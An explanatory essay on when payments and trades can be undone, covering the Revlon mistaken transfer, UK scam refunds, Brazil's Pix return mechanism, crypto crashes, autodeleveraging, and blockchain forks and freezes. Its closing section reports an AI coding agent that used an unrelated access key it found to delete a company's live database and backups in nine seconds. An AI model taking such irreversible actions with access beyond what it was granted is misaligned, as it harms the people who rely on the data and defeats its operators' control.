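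Some lenders agreed to return what they had received, about $385 million, according to Choate (2022). Others, represented by hedge funds and other investment managers, kept more than $500 million. Many people thought Revlon was insolvent, and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A fund that had lent $100 million could have sold the loan for $30 million at most, but now had $100 million in cash.

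People who receive money by mistake normally have to give it back. New York law makes an exception called discharge for value, which can protect a creditor who receives money that the debtor really owes. In February 2021 a federal district court ruled that the lenders could keep the money under this exception. Loeb & Loeb (2022) list the four findings behind the ruling:

- Revlon owed the lenders money on the day of the payment.
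- Each lender received exactly what Revlon owed it.
- Neither the lenders nor their managers had tricked Citibank into paying.
- None of them had notice of the mistake.

The exception gives creditors certainty, because a lender that has received what it was owed can close its books without investigating why the money came. New York's highest court adopted the rule in 1991 in Banque Worms, a case in which a bank mistakenly repaid a client's loan and the lender kept the money.

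In September 2022 a federal appeals court overturned the Revlon ruling for two reasons. First, the lenders should have suspected a mistake. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) cites the low price of Revlon's debt as one of the warning signs, since a company in that much trouble rarely repays a loan early. Second, Revlon's loan was not yet due, whereas the loan in Banque Worms was, as the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) noted. The lender in Banque Worms was therefore entitled to the money on the day it arrived.

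The district judge had thought it unreasonable to expect the lenders to suspect that such a large bank had made such a large mistake. But Dickinson Law, which worked on a brief arguing that the lenders should not keep the money, found five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars. The appeal judges, like Mance in his dissent in the Quoine case, considered what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised.

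Citibank's transfers remained final throughout the dispute. After two years of litigation, the appeals court held that the lenders had to send the money back, but it did not revoke the original transfers. A court can order a new payment in the opposite direction, but that order is worth little if the recipient has spent the money or gone bankrupt.

### Who bears the loss

Systems for large transfers, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the UK, make each payment final when the central bank moves the money between the two banks' accounts. The sender can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank usually needs its customer's consent to return it. Whoever made the mistake therefore bears the loss at first and has to pursue the recipient. This is the company if its clerk types the wrong account number, or the bank if the bank makes the error, as Citibank did.

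Card payments work very differently. Suppose a customer pays an online shop $200 by card and the goods never arrive. She complains to the bank that issued her card, which can take the $200 back from the shop's bank through the card network. This is called a chargeback. The shop's bank then takes the $200 from the shop, usually plus a fee. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as proof of delivery, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. Cardholders often have about 120 days to complain.

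If the shop has closed, its bank normally bears the loss. Banks therefore hold back part of the income of businesses that take payment long before they deliver, such as travel agents. Who bears the loss from a stolen card depends on who could have checked the buyer's identity. An online shop usually bears it, unless the card issuer confirmed the buyer's identity during the purchase. When a thief uses a stolen chip card in a physical shop, the issuer usually pays. Shops recover some of these costs through higher prices, so customers pay for part of the protection even if they never use it.

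Instant payments are as convenient as card payments and reach the recipient within seconds, at any hour, but as with large transfers, the sender has no general right to take them back. This helps criminals who trick people into sending them money, for example by posing as a builder or a bank's fraud department. The UK calls this authorised push payment fraud, and consumers there lost £460 million to it in 2023.

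### The UK makes banks refund victims

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for this kind of scam. If a fake builder persuades a customer to send £10,000, her bank normally has to refund her within five business days. The bank can deduct up to £100 and recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money.

The scheme compensates victims without reversing the transfer, so the criminal keeps whatever the banks cannot recover. It covers up to £85,000 per claim. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, ordinary disputes about the quality of goods, and customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise too careless.

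Some banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, its members returned 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at other firms. Charging the receiving firm was the more unusual change. Receiving firms had rarely paid anything before and had little financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, studied the scheme's first year. Compared with 2023, the value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded, including losses from scams outside the scheme, rose from 54% to 65%. For claims that qualified, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the eighteen months to March 2026.

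It is harder to tell how much of the fall in fraud the scheme caused. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. Fraud was also falling before the scheme began. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) puts losses in the first half of 2024 at £145 million, 18% lower than a year earlier. Firms had seen the final rules in December 2023 and may have prepared early, but the earlier fall could also have come from an existing trend.

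Differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms that received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with firms responding to the prospect of having to pay, although firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve somewhat the next anyway.

The financial benefit is small and may be zero. Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. But losses on international scams, which the scheme does not cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims have not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million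 gain. Frontier thinks the true figure is higher because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme, partly through criminals' use of AI, but it could not measure this.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objects that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or through telecoms companies. The complaint seems fair. A bank can spot a suspicious account, but a website that carries a fake investment advertisement could stop the scam earlier, and it pays nothing if it fails to.

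### Brazil follows the money

Since 2021, Brazil has tried to recover stolen money through a special return mechanism (MED) in Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. MED also covers operational failures. Pix handled 79.8 billion payments worth R$35.3 trillion in 2025, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026).

A victim has 80 days to report a fraudulent payment. In the original version, the victim's bank notified the receiving bank, which froze what was left in the recipient's account and investigated. If the receiving bank agreed there was fraud, it returned the frozen money.

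Brazil's Special Return Mechanism (Mecanismo Especial de Devolução) recovered an average of 9.3% of contested money in 2025, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Very little was usually left to recover because criminals quickly spread the money across other accounts, and banks could freeze only the first one.

The new version follows the money further:

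1. The victim's bank opens a recovery request in a central directory.
2. The directory traces later payments out of the first account, and an algorithm picks those most likely to have carried the stolen money.
3. The banks that received those payments freeze the money and have up to seven days to decide whether each account holder took part in the fraud.
4. If the victim's bank asks for a refund, the directory requests money from one account after another until it has recovered the full amount or run out of accounts.

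In the central bank's example, a criminal steals 1,000. The first and third accounts are empty, the second holds 200 and the fourth holds 50. The last has 800 frozen, and the system takes the remaining 750 from it. The victim gets everything back, but full recovery will presumably be rare.

The system takes money from an account only if every transfer linking it to the original theft is confirmed as fraud. If the criminal spends the money at an honest shop, the shop keeps it. This protects people who relied on a later payment, unlike the cancellations of May 2010, which left some traders with only half of a hedged position. But it also lets criminals put the money out of reach by buying something they can resell.

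Banks had to start using the new process in February 2026, and tracing beyond the first account began on 11 May, as Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) confirms. José (2026) reports that victims could get their money back within 11 days and that successful frauds are expected to fall by up to 40%. In March the central bank was still designing ways to measure the results, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026).

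The table compares who bears the loss if someone sends 1,000 to a fraudulent seller who then disappears with the money:

| Payment | Payer | Payer's bank | Seller's bank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bank transfer without a refund scheme | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| UK instant payment, eligible claim | 0–100 | 450–500 | 450–500 |
| Pix, if the banks find no money to freeze | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

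### False disputes

Reversible payments allow payers to commit fraud by making false claims. For example, a cardholder may receive a $200 jacket and tell her bank that it never arrived. If the shop cannot prove delivery, it loses the jacket, the $200 and the chargeback fee. Many shops don't contest small disputes because collecting the evidence costs more than the sale was worth.

Band's *Banco Central amplia prazo de contestação do Pix MED para 80 dias* describes the same trick with Pix, and a cleverer one. A criminal sends a shopkeeper R$500, then calls to say it was a mistake and ask for it back. The shopkeeper sends R$500 as a new payment. The criminal then reports the original payment as fraud, and the bank takes another R$500 from the shopkeeper's account, leaving him R$500 worse off. Pix also lets recipients return a payment directly, which is safer because it ties the refund to the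 original payment.

From 1 September 2026, people in Brazil who lose money through a false claim have 80 days to contest it instead of 30. They can submit invoices, messages and proof of delivery. The longer period helps honest sellers, but it can leave a refund in doubt for almost three months. Brazil made false claims easier to file in October 2025 by requiring banks to put a dispute button in their apps. The central bank has since been reviewing the button, partly to prevent misuse.

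False claims seem less common in the UK scheme. Frontier found that firms had rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, though this counts only the lies that firms could prove, and a few firms suspected more. False claims are also harder to profit from under this scheme. The banks pay the refund, so a customer who invents a scam gains only if the account that received the payment belongs to someone who will share the money.

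Refunds could also make honest people careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become much less cautious. This is weak evidence, because only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, and it could not have made the others less careful.

### How long should a payment wait?

Another option is to delay finality, so that the sender or the bank has time to stop a payment. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 72 hours. A longer delay catches more mistakes, but recipients also wait longer for every correct payment.

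A simple model illustrates the choice. It is not an estimate for any real system. Suppose that:

- *p* is the chance that a payment is wrong
- *h* is the rate per hour at which people notice errors
- *c* is the cost of each hour's delay, as a fraction of the payment
- *T* is the delay in hours

The chance that nobody has noticed an error after *T* hours is e^(−hT). If an error becomes a total loss once the payment is final, the expected cost for each dollar sent is:

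p·e^(−hT) + cT

The first part falls as the delay grows, and the second part rises. The best delay is the point at which another hour would cost exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

T = ln(ph/c) / h

This applies when *ph* is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first moments of delay cost more than they save, and the payment should be final immediately.

Take *p* = 0.001, so that one payment in a thousand is wrong, and *h* = 0.5, so that people take two hours on average to notice. Let *c* = 0.00001, which is equivalent to interest of about 9% a year. The best delay is then about 7.8 hours. For a payment of $10,000, the costs are:

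| Delay | Expected loss from errors | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $10.00 | $0.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 hour | $6.07 | $0.10 | $6.17 |
| 4 hours | $1.35 | $0.40 | $1.75 |
| 7.8 hours | $0.20 | $0.78 | $0.98 |
| 24 hours | Under $0.01 | $2.40 | $2.40 |

In the model, the best delay depends heavily on *p*, the probability that a payment is wrong. If only one payment in 100,000 is wrong, the best delay is zero. If a bank's software can pick out payments with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the best delay for those is 17 hours. This supports holding suspicious payments and letting the rest through.

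Delaying payments does little to stop scams that victims discover slowly. Frontier cites evidence that victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. With reporting that slow, the optimal delay in the model is zero even if one payment in ten is a scam, because hardly anyone would notice in time. Refunds make more sense for these victims, since a bank can pay a refund long after the transfer is final.

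The model leaves out two important costs. One is that a party may fail during the delay. If a seller ships goods and the buyer goes bankrupt before the payment becomes final, the seller may end up with neither the money nor the goods, much like the banks that had paid Herstatt.

Other payments may also depend on the money. Suppose a customer pays a shop, which uses the money to pay a wholesaler, which then pays a factory. If each payment is delayed by 7.8 hours, the factory waits more than 23 hours. If one of these businesses has to pay wages that afternoon, it may need to borrow or miss the payment. The model includes the cost of delay for only one payment at a time, so its recommended delay is too long when money moves quickly through a chain.

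### Final payments or refunds?

The best argument for finality is that it lets the recipient act immediately. Someone selling a used car to a stranger can hand over the keys when an instant payment arrives. If the buyer could take the money back for three months, the seller would have to trust him, wait, or charge more to cover the risk. New York's banks caused the same problem in 1974 by making payments recallable until the next morning.

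Finality also keeps one bankruptcy from undoing other people's payments. Some countries had a "zero-hour" rule, which treated a bankruptcy as if it had begun at the start of that day. If a court closed a bank at 3 p.m., its liquidator could try to reclaim a payment the bank had made at 10 a.m., even if the recipient had already passed the money on. A 1998 EU directive protects payments in designated systems from this rule.

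Supporters of refunds argue that correcting a few bad payments takes less effort than preventing them all. A ten-second check on every Pix payment in 2025 would have taken people about 220 million hours. The five transfers that Dickinson Law found suggest that even careful institutions sometimes make mistakes. A customer also knows much less than her bank about who owns the account she is paying.

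This argument works well for honest mistakes. Citibank recovered $385 million from lenders that agreed to return it, and those lenders lost nothing they were entitled to that day. The argument works less well for fraud, because the money is usually gone before anyone tries to correct the payment, and a refund only moves the loss to somebody else. The UK scheme seems to have reduced fraud by making banks spend more on prevention, which accounts for £31 million to £42 million of their estimated extra yearly costs.

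For everyday payments, the UK's approach looks best because an honest seller keeps the money and a deceived buyer can still get a refund from the banks. With a chargeback or a false Pix claim, the refund can come out of an honest seller's account. The banks can afford the UK scheme because the payments are small. More than 99% of eligible claims are below the £85,000 limit, while Citibank's mistake was roughly 8,000 times as large as the biggest refund the scheme requires. For transfers of that size, delaying or double-checking the payment makes more sense than asking other banks to insure it.

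## Crypto exchanges and blockchains

Banks can hold or refund a payment because they keep the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange such as Coinbase or Binance also keeps its customers' accounts. It holds their coins and records each customer's balance in its own database, and most trades between customers change only that database, as Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026) explain in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*. The exchange can therefore reverse a trade by changing the balances back, as Quoine did in 2017.

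A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and no single company can edit it. The people who run those computers (miners on Bitcoin, validators on Ethereum) add transactions in batches called blocks. A Bitcoin payment gets harder to reverse with every block that follows it, so people receiving large sums often wait for six blocks, or about an hour. On Ethereum, validators deposit ether, and a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have confirmed it, normally after about 13 minutes. Validators who confirm a block and later back a conflicting history lose some or all of their deposits.

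The finality of blockchain transactions depends on people running the same software. If nearly all validators install a version that moves coins from one account to another, the coins move. A theft can therefore be undone only by quickly persuading many people to install such a version.

### Ether at ten cents

At 12:30 p.m. Pacific time on 21 June 2017, a customer of GDAX, an exchange owned by Coinbase, placed an order to sell several million dollars' worth of ether at any price. Finance Magnates' *Ethereum Flash Crash Causes ETH to Temporarily Trade as Low as $0.10* (2017) quotes GDAX's head, Adam White, as saying that this order alone pushed the price from $317.81 to $224.48. The fall triggered about 800 stop orders and forced sales for customers trading with borrowed money, and ether briefly traded at 10 cents. Roberts (2017) reported the next day in *Traders Get Burned In Ethereum Flash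 Crash* that the price soon recovered.

GDAX let the trades stand and at first offered nothing to customers who lost money. Two days later, it agreed to credit those who had sold through a stop order or a margin call, restoring their accounts to their value just before the fall (Fortune, 2017).

If a stop order had sold a customer's 10 ether at $5 each, for example, she would have received $50 for coins worth about $3,178. GDAX would owe her the other $3,128, and the buyer would keep the coins. According to a post on freeCodeCamp, one buyer made a profit of about $1.14 million, which a reversal would have taken away. The reported return of 300,000% implies a stake of less than $400.

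The price had recovered before GDAX promised anybody money, so neither cancellation nor compensation explains the rebound. Compensation spared customers a permanent loss without leaving any buyer with only one side of a hedged trade. But it also protected people who had chosen to borrow, which may encourage them to borrow more next time. The terms did not mention customers who had panicked and sold by hand, although they had lost money in the same few seconds.

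### Exchanges that did reverse trades

Two years earlier, Gemini, another US exchange, had reversed a trade after a customer's order pushed bitcoin to $2,200, about $1,800 above the market price. Winklevoss (2015), in *Our Guidelines For Trade Reversals*, said Gemini had acted because the order disrupted the market, whatever the customer's reason for placing it. Gemini's user agreement allowed reversals, and the exchange removed the trades from its public price history. It planned to stop any future order as soon as the order moved the price by more than 20%.

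The crypto exchange OKEX rolled back about an hour and a half of trading in March 2018, according to an article on the website of Deribit, a crypto derivatives exchange. OKEX's bitcoin futures had fallen from $7,000 to as low as $4,755 while bitcoin stayed near $7,000 elsewhere. Customers whose positions OKEX had forcibly closed were delighted, but those who had bought during the fall complained that they had taken a risk for nothing.

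In November 2019, two exchanges that supplied prices to Deribit briefly reported a bitcoin price of zero. A bug let one of the zeros into Deribit's average, which fell to $7,800 while bitcoin traded at $9,000, and forced sales followed. Deribit let the trades stand and used company funds to compensate traders who lost money.

The Deribit article, which defends the exchange's own choice, argues that rollbacks are especially dangerous in crypto. Firms often buy on one exchange and sell on another, so a rollback can leave them with only one side of the trade, as happened to hedged buyers in May 2010. Refunds avoid this problem if the exchange can afford them, which is easier after 800 bad orders than after a market-wide crash.

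### Nineteen billion dollars of forced closings

That larger crash came on Friday 10 October 2025, when cryptocurrency prices fell sharply over about half an hour amid worries about US tariffs, then partly rebounded. Exchanges closed $19.1 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to The Block's *Bitcoin recovers above $114,000 as crypto market stabilizes from historic wipeout* (2025).

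Garcia Ocampo and colleagues describe a reported $19 billion as losses, but the figure seems to measure the size of the positions, which is much larger than the amount traders had put in. If the average trader had borrowed enough to hold positions worth ten times their own money, traders would have had about $1.9 billion of their own money in them. But the figure also misses many positions, because most exchanges publish only one or two forced closings per second. Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange with complete public records, accounted for half of the reported total but had held only 5% of open futures positions before the crash.

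Most crypto derivatives are perpetual futures, contracts that pay traders for changes in a coin's price and never expire. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral (Chitra, 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). At that level, a 0.8% price move against the position wipes out the collateral.

A more typical trader might put up $1,000 and buy futures on 100 coins at $100 each, a position of $10,000. If the price falls, this is what happens:

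1. At $91 she has lost $900, and the exchange's program starts selling her position. This is called liquidation.
2. If it sells at $90 or more, her $1,000 covers the loss.
3. If buyers have vanished and the best price is $88, the loss is $1,200. She has nothing left, and $200 is missing.
4. The exchange pays the $200 from an insurance fund.
5. If the fund is empty, the exchange takes the $200 from somebody who was winning.

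Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger another, like the chains of stop orders on older exchanges. Many traders had also put up coins as collateral, so the fall in prices reduced its value while increasing their losses.

### Closing the winners' positions

The last of those steps is called autodeleveraging. Suppose another trader bet on a fall by selling futures on 100 coins at $100. With the price at $88, he has made $1,200. The exchange closes his position against the loser's at $90, the price at which her collateral ran out. He receives $1,000, so the missing $200 comes out of his profit.

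He also loses his position, even if he wanted to keep it. If the price bounces back to $97, he is better off, because his bet would then have been worth only $300. But he may have held 100 coins and sold the futures as insurance. If the price keeps falling to $70, he loses another $1,800 on the coins with nothing to offset it.

A clearing house such as LME Clear can call on its members for money and settle disputes in court later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is much harder for crypto exchanges. Their customers are spread around the world, often use pseudonyms, and would rush to withdraw if they expected to share a loss the next day. So an exchange announces its loss-sharing formula in advance and applies it as soon as a loss occurs.

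Nearly all large exchanges use a formula that BitMEX introduced in 2016. It ranks winners by profit multiplied by leverage and closes the highest-ranked positions first. If $300 is missing and two winners have made $800 and $400, the one ranked first may lose all $300. A proportional rule would take $200 from the winner who made $800 and $100 from the other. Chitra argues that the proportional rule is the fairest, but proves that no rule can be fully fair to traders while keeping the exchange solvent and protecting its income.

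On 10 October Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in about 12 minutes. Chitra estimates the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. The main difficulty is that the exchange has to decide how much to take before it knows what price the losing positions will fetch. In a later simulation, Chitra and colleagues found a method that would have reduced the excess to about $3 million, although they developed and tested it on the same crash.

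Autodeleveraging may also have helped to stop the fall. Matching the loser's position with a winner's needs no new buyer, so it avoids the further price drop that selling her 100 coins on the open market would have caused. Hyperliquid's forced matching began at 21:16 UTC, and Binance put the lowest prices at 21:20 to 21:21 in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*. The timing is consistent with autodeleveraging having helped, but it is weak evidence because so much else was happening in those five minutes.

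### What Binance paid for

Binance, the largest exchange, had a brief outage during the crash, and some customers could not close their positions. Three tokens that many customers used as collateral also fell far below their normal value on Binance. One of them, USDe, is supposed to be worth a dollar but dropped to 65 cents. Binance's program then liquidated the positions of customers whose collateral was still worth much more elsewhere.

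Binance paid these customers about $283 million within two days, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). The company said this covered their losses in full, but a press estimate cited by Garcia Ocampo and colleagues put the losses at $600 million. Binance denied that the three tokens had caused the crash, arguing that their worst falls came after 21:36, a quarter of an hour after the market's low.

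At first Binance refused to compensate anybody else. Its co-founder Yi He, quoted in CoinGlass' *Binance to compensate some users after several markets depeg*, ruled out paying for market losses or unrealized profits. That would seem to exclude traders whose winning positions Binance had closed. After more criticism, Binance promised another $300 million to customers it had liquidated and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

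The first payment followed a sensible principle. Binance covered the losses caused by its own faulty prices, and customers bore the losses they would have suffered on any exchange. Nasdaq made a similar distinction in Stockholm when it cancelled trades after its own fault but not after Citigroup's. The second payment is harder to explain this way and looks more like an attempt to keep customers.

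### A partial recovery

Bitcoin had started that Friday at around $121,000. By early Monday it had regained rather more than half of its fall, but the gain did not last:

| Date in 2025 | Bitcoin price |
|---|---:|
| 10 October, low | Below $105,000 |
| 13 October | $114,738 |
| 3 November | Below $107,000 |
| 11 November | Below $105,000 |

The November prices come from Bloomberg's *Cryptocurrencies Slump as October Liquidations Repel Buyers* (2025) and Fortune (2025). Smaller coins did worse. According to the OECD, the total value of cryptocurrencies fell from $4.4 trillion in October to $3 trillion at the start of 2026, and kept falling until at least April.

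This crash offers only mixed support for the idea that markets recover without trade cancellations. Prices turned around within an hour, and no large platform collapsed. But the fall began with real news, bitcoin gave up its rebound within a month, and big investors' demand was weakening for other reasons. Cancelling trades would probably not have changed that, and it would have been nearly impossible, because a couple of hundred exchanges in different countries would have had to agree on which trades to cancel.

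Autodeleveraging left past trades on the record but closed some winning contracts early, at a price the winners had not chosen. The LME also took winners' profits in the nickel crisis, but crypto exchanges had published their autodeleveraging formulas beforehand.

People disagree about whether this drove traders away. Chitra found that Hyperliquid had lost almost half of its open positions by the end of November, and some traders blamed its aggressive forced closings. Binance also closed winners' positions, more excessively by Chitra's account, but its open positions had recovered.

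### The DAO and Ethereum's fork

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 a hacker found that it paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance. Somebody with 100 ether in the fund could withdraw the same 100 repeatedly. The hacker took about $60 million when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

The DAO's rules protected most of its investors by holding withdrawn ether for several weeks before anyone could spend it. The hacker still had not been able to move the money on 20 July, when most of the people running Ethereum switched to new software that moved the stolen ether to a place where investors could claim it. This kind of change is called a hard fork, because anyone who keeps the old software ends up with a different ledger. Some people kept the old software on the principle that nobody should rewrite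 a blockchain, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

The Ethereum fork changed only the balances connected with The DAO. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* points out that this was not a rollback, which would have erased every transaction since the theft.

### Why nobody reversed the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Some people called for a rollback, but Ethereum's developers never seriously considered one. Tim Beiko, a lead developer, said that nothing in Ethereum's rules distinguished the theft from a legitimate transaction (quoted in U.Today's *Beiko*, 2025). The thieves had tricked Bybit's staff into approving the transfer. The ether could be moved immediately, and the thieves soon began to spread it across many accounts.

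The way a ledger keeps its records affects how a payment can be reversed. On Bitcoin, each payment spends particular coins from an earlier payment, so cancelling one also invalidates every later payment made with the same coins. Ethereum records only how much each account holds. The journalist Laura Shin, cited by DL News, noted that Ethereum therefore has no single chain of custody to unwind. Developers could have written software to subtract the stolen ether from the first thief's account, but that would have achieved nothing once the account was empty.

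Erasing everything since the theft would have harmed people who had nothing to do with it. Suppose a thief steals 1,000 ether at noon, when ether is worth $2,500:

- At 12:10 an honest trader buys 400 of them for $1 million in dollar tokens.
- By 1 p.m. the trader has sold the ether on an exchange and withdrawn $1 million to a bank.
- At 3 p.m. validators restore the ledger to the way it was at 11:59.

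The victim has 1,000 ether again. The trader gets back the dollar tokens and still has the money in the bank. The exchange has paid out $1 million for ether that, according to the restored ledger, it never received. Restoring Ethereum to 11:59 does not reverse transactions at banks or on other blockchains, so every hour of delay adds more payments of this kind. Thousands of other people also lose the transactions they made between noon and 3 p.m.

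Flow, a much smaller blockchain, faced this problem after a theft of about $3.9 million in December 2025. Its foundation proposed restoring the ledger to an earlier state. Operators of bridges, services that move tokens between blockchains, objected that people who had moved tokens out of Flow after that point would have them on both blockchains, while people who had moved tokens in would lose them. The foundation dropped the idea, kept the ledger's history and dealt with the affected accounts individually.

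### How Sui's validators recovered $162 million

Sui's validators managed a narrower reversal in May 2025, after a hacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange program on the Sui blockchain. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, the hacker deposited almost worthless tokens, which the program overvalued, and withdrew valuable ones worth about $223 million. The hacker moved some of the money off Sui at once, but $162 million was still in two accounts there.

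According to Chainflow, one of the validators, validators set their software to ignore any transaction from those accounts. This froze the money but could not return it, because only the hacker could sign a payment from either account. Returning it therefore required a change to Sui's rules. The proposed upgrade would let another address act as the hacker's accounts for exactly two transactions, which anyone could inspect beforehand.

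Validators began voting on the proposal on 27 May, with votes weighted by the coins behind each validator. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) required validators with more than half of those coins to vote, and more votes for than against. The foundation left its own coins out of the count. Validators with 90.9% of the total voted yes, and the vote ended after two days. The money went to an account that needed four of six keys to unlock, with two each held by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm. Cetus planned to cover the rest of its users' losses from its own reserves and a loan from the foundation.

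Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared Sui's recovery to The DAO's fork. Both worked because the stolen money was still in known accounts and no honest person had accepted any of it, so taking it back did not undo anyone else's payment. Sui's validators had to create the delay themselves by ignoring the hacker's transactions. To save Bybit's ether the same way, Ethereum's far larger and less coordinated group of validators would have had to act within minutes.

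### Who else can use the power to reverse?

If validators can ignore a thief's transactions, they can also ignore those of a dissident or a company that has displeased the government. They may have no choice, because courts and police can order people to use a power they are known to have.

In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service. Some of the stolen ether was frozen on Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Arbitrum's Security Council, a small elected group with emergency powers, froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, as reported in The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Other crypto firms planned to use the frozen ether to repay Kelp's users.

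Another group of victims then claimed the ether. American courts had awarded several families damages against North Korea for acts of terrorism, but North Korea had never paid, and it owed them more than $877 million, according to Unchained. Investigators had blamed North Korean hackers for the theft, so the families argued that the ether was North Korea's property. On 1 May their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, used a post on Arbitrum's discussion forum to serve its token holders with a notice barring them from moving the ether. According to The Defiant, a judge later let the token holders vote to hand the ether to Aave, a lending service leading the repayment effort, but did not decide who finally owns it.

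If nobody had been able to freeze the ether, the families' claim would have been worthless, and so would the claims of Kelp's users. The power to reverse led to a lawsuit because it had saved ether worth suing over, and it seems better for a court to decide who gets the ether than for a hacker to keep it. The objection is stronger in countries where courts do whatever the government wants.

Companies that issue dollar tokens have had the same power for years. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the analysis firm TRM Labs, reports that the issuer Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that its rival Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. But the hackers still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. According to Martin's *Binance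 hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026), Binance said it had frozen around $3 billion in all and promised to cover the losses.

Arbitrum's council recovered another $30 million of the stolen money. In *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) took this as a reminder of how much control a few people have over the network. The council can freeze money in an emergency, but its power is limited because token holders vote on where the money goes. A vote on returning some of the coins to Binance had reached the minimum turnout by early December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

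### Reversible tokens and time locks

Some designers would rather build reversal into a token from the start than improvise it after a theft. In 2022 Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed reversible versions of Ethereum's two most common types of token. The sender could dispute a transfer for a short period afterward, perhaps a few days. A panel of judges would decide from the evidence whether to freeze the tokens. After a fuller hearing, the judges would either return them to the sender or release them to the recipient. Once the dispute period had passed, the transfer would be final.

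This resembles Brazil's system for returning fraudulent Pix payments, and it would invite the same false claims and make careful sellers wait. Traders would also need to know how old each token's last transfer was, because a token that somebody might still claim is worth less. The judges would be obvious targets for bribes, threats and court orders.

A time-locked transfer lets the owner of the funds, rather than a judge, stop a payment. An exchange might keep 10,000 ether in a program that delays every withdrawal by 24 hours, and keep in another building a second key that can only cancel withdrawals. If thieves trick the staff into approving a transfer, as they did at Bybit, the exchange has a day to notice and cancel it. Nobody outside the exchange can block its payments, and because the ether has not yet moved, cancelling does not take it back from anyone.

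A thief who gets the second key can block every withdrawal and perhaps demand a ransom, so the program needs some way to replace that key. The larger problem is that exchanges have to pay customers quickly. The hackers emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets, which exchanges use for everyday withdrawals, and few customers would accept waiting a day for each one. An exchange can lock up its reserves and keep only a few hours' worth of withdrawals immediately available. It would still lose money in a theft, but probably an amount it could afford to repay.

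## What can be undone when an AI agent acts

A delay on withdrawals gives an exchange time to stop a theft. Cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage, may likewise wait a day or two before erasing a customer's data in case the request was a mistake. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's whole database through a method that had no such delay.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

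PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On Friday 24 April its founder, Crane, had the AI coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, working on a test version of the system. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

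On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

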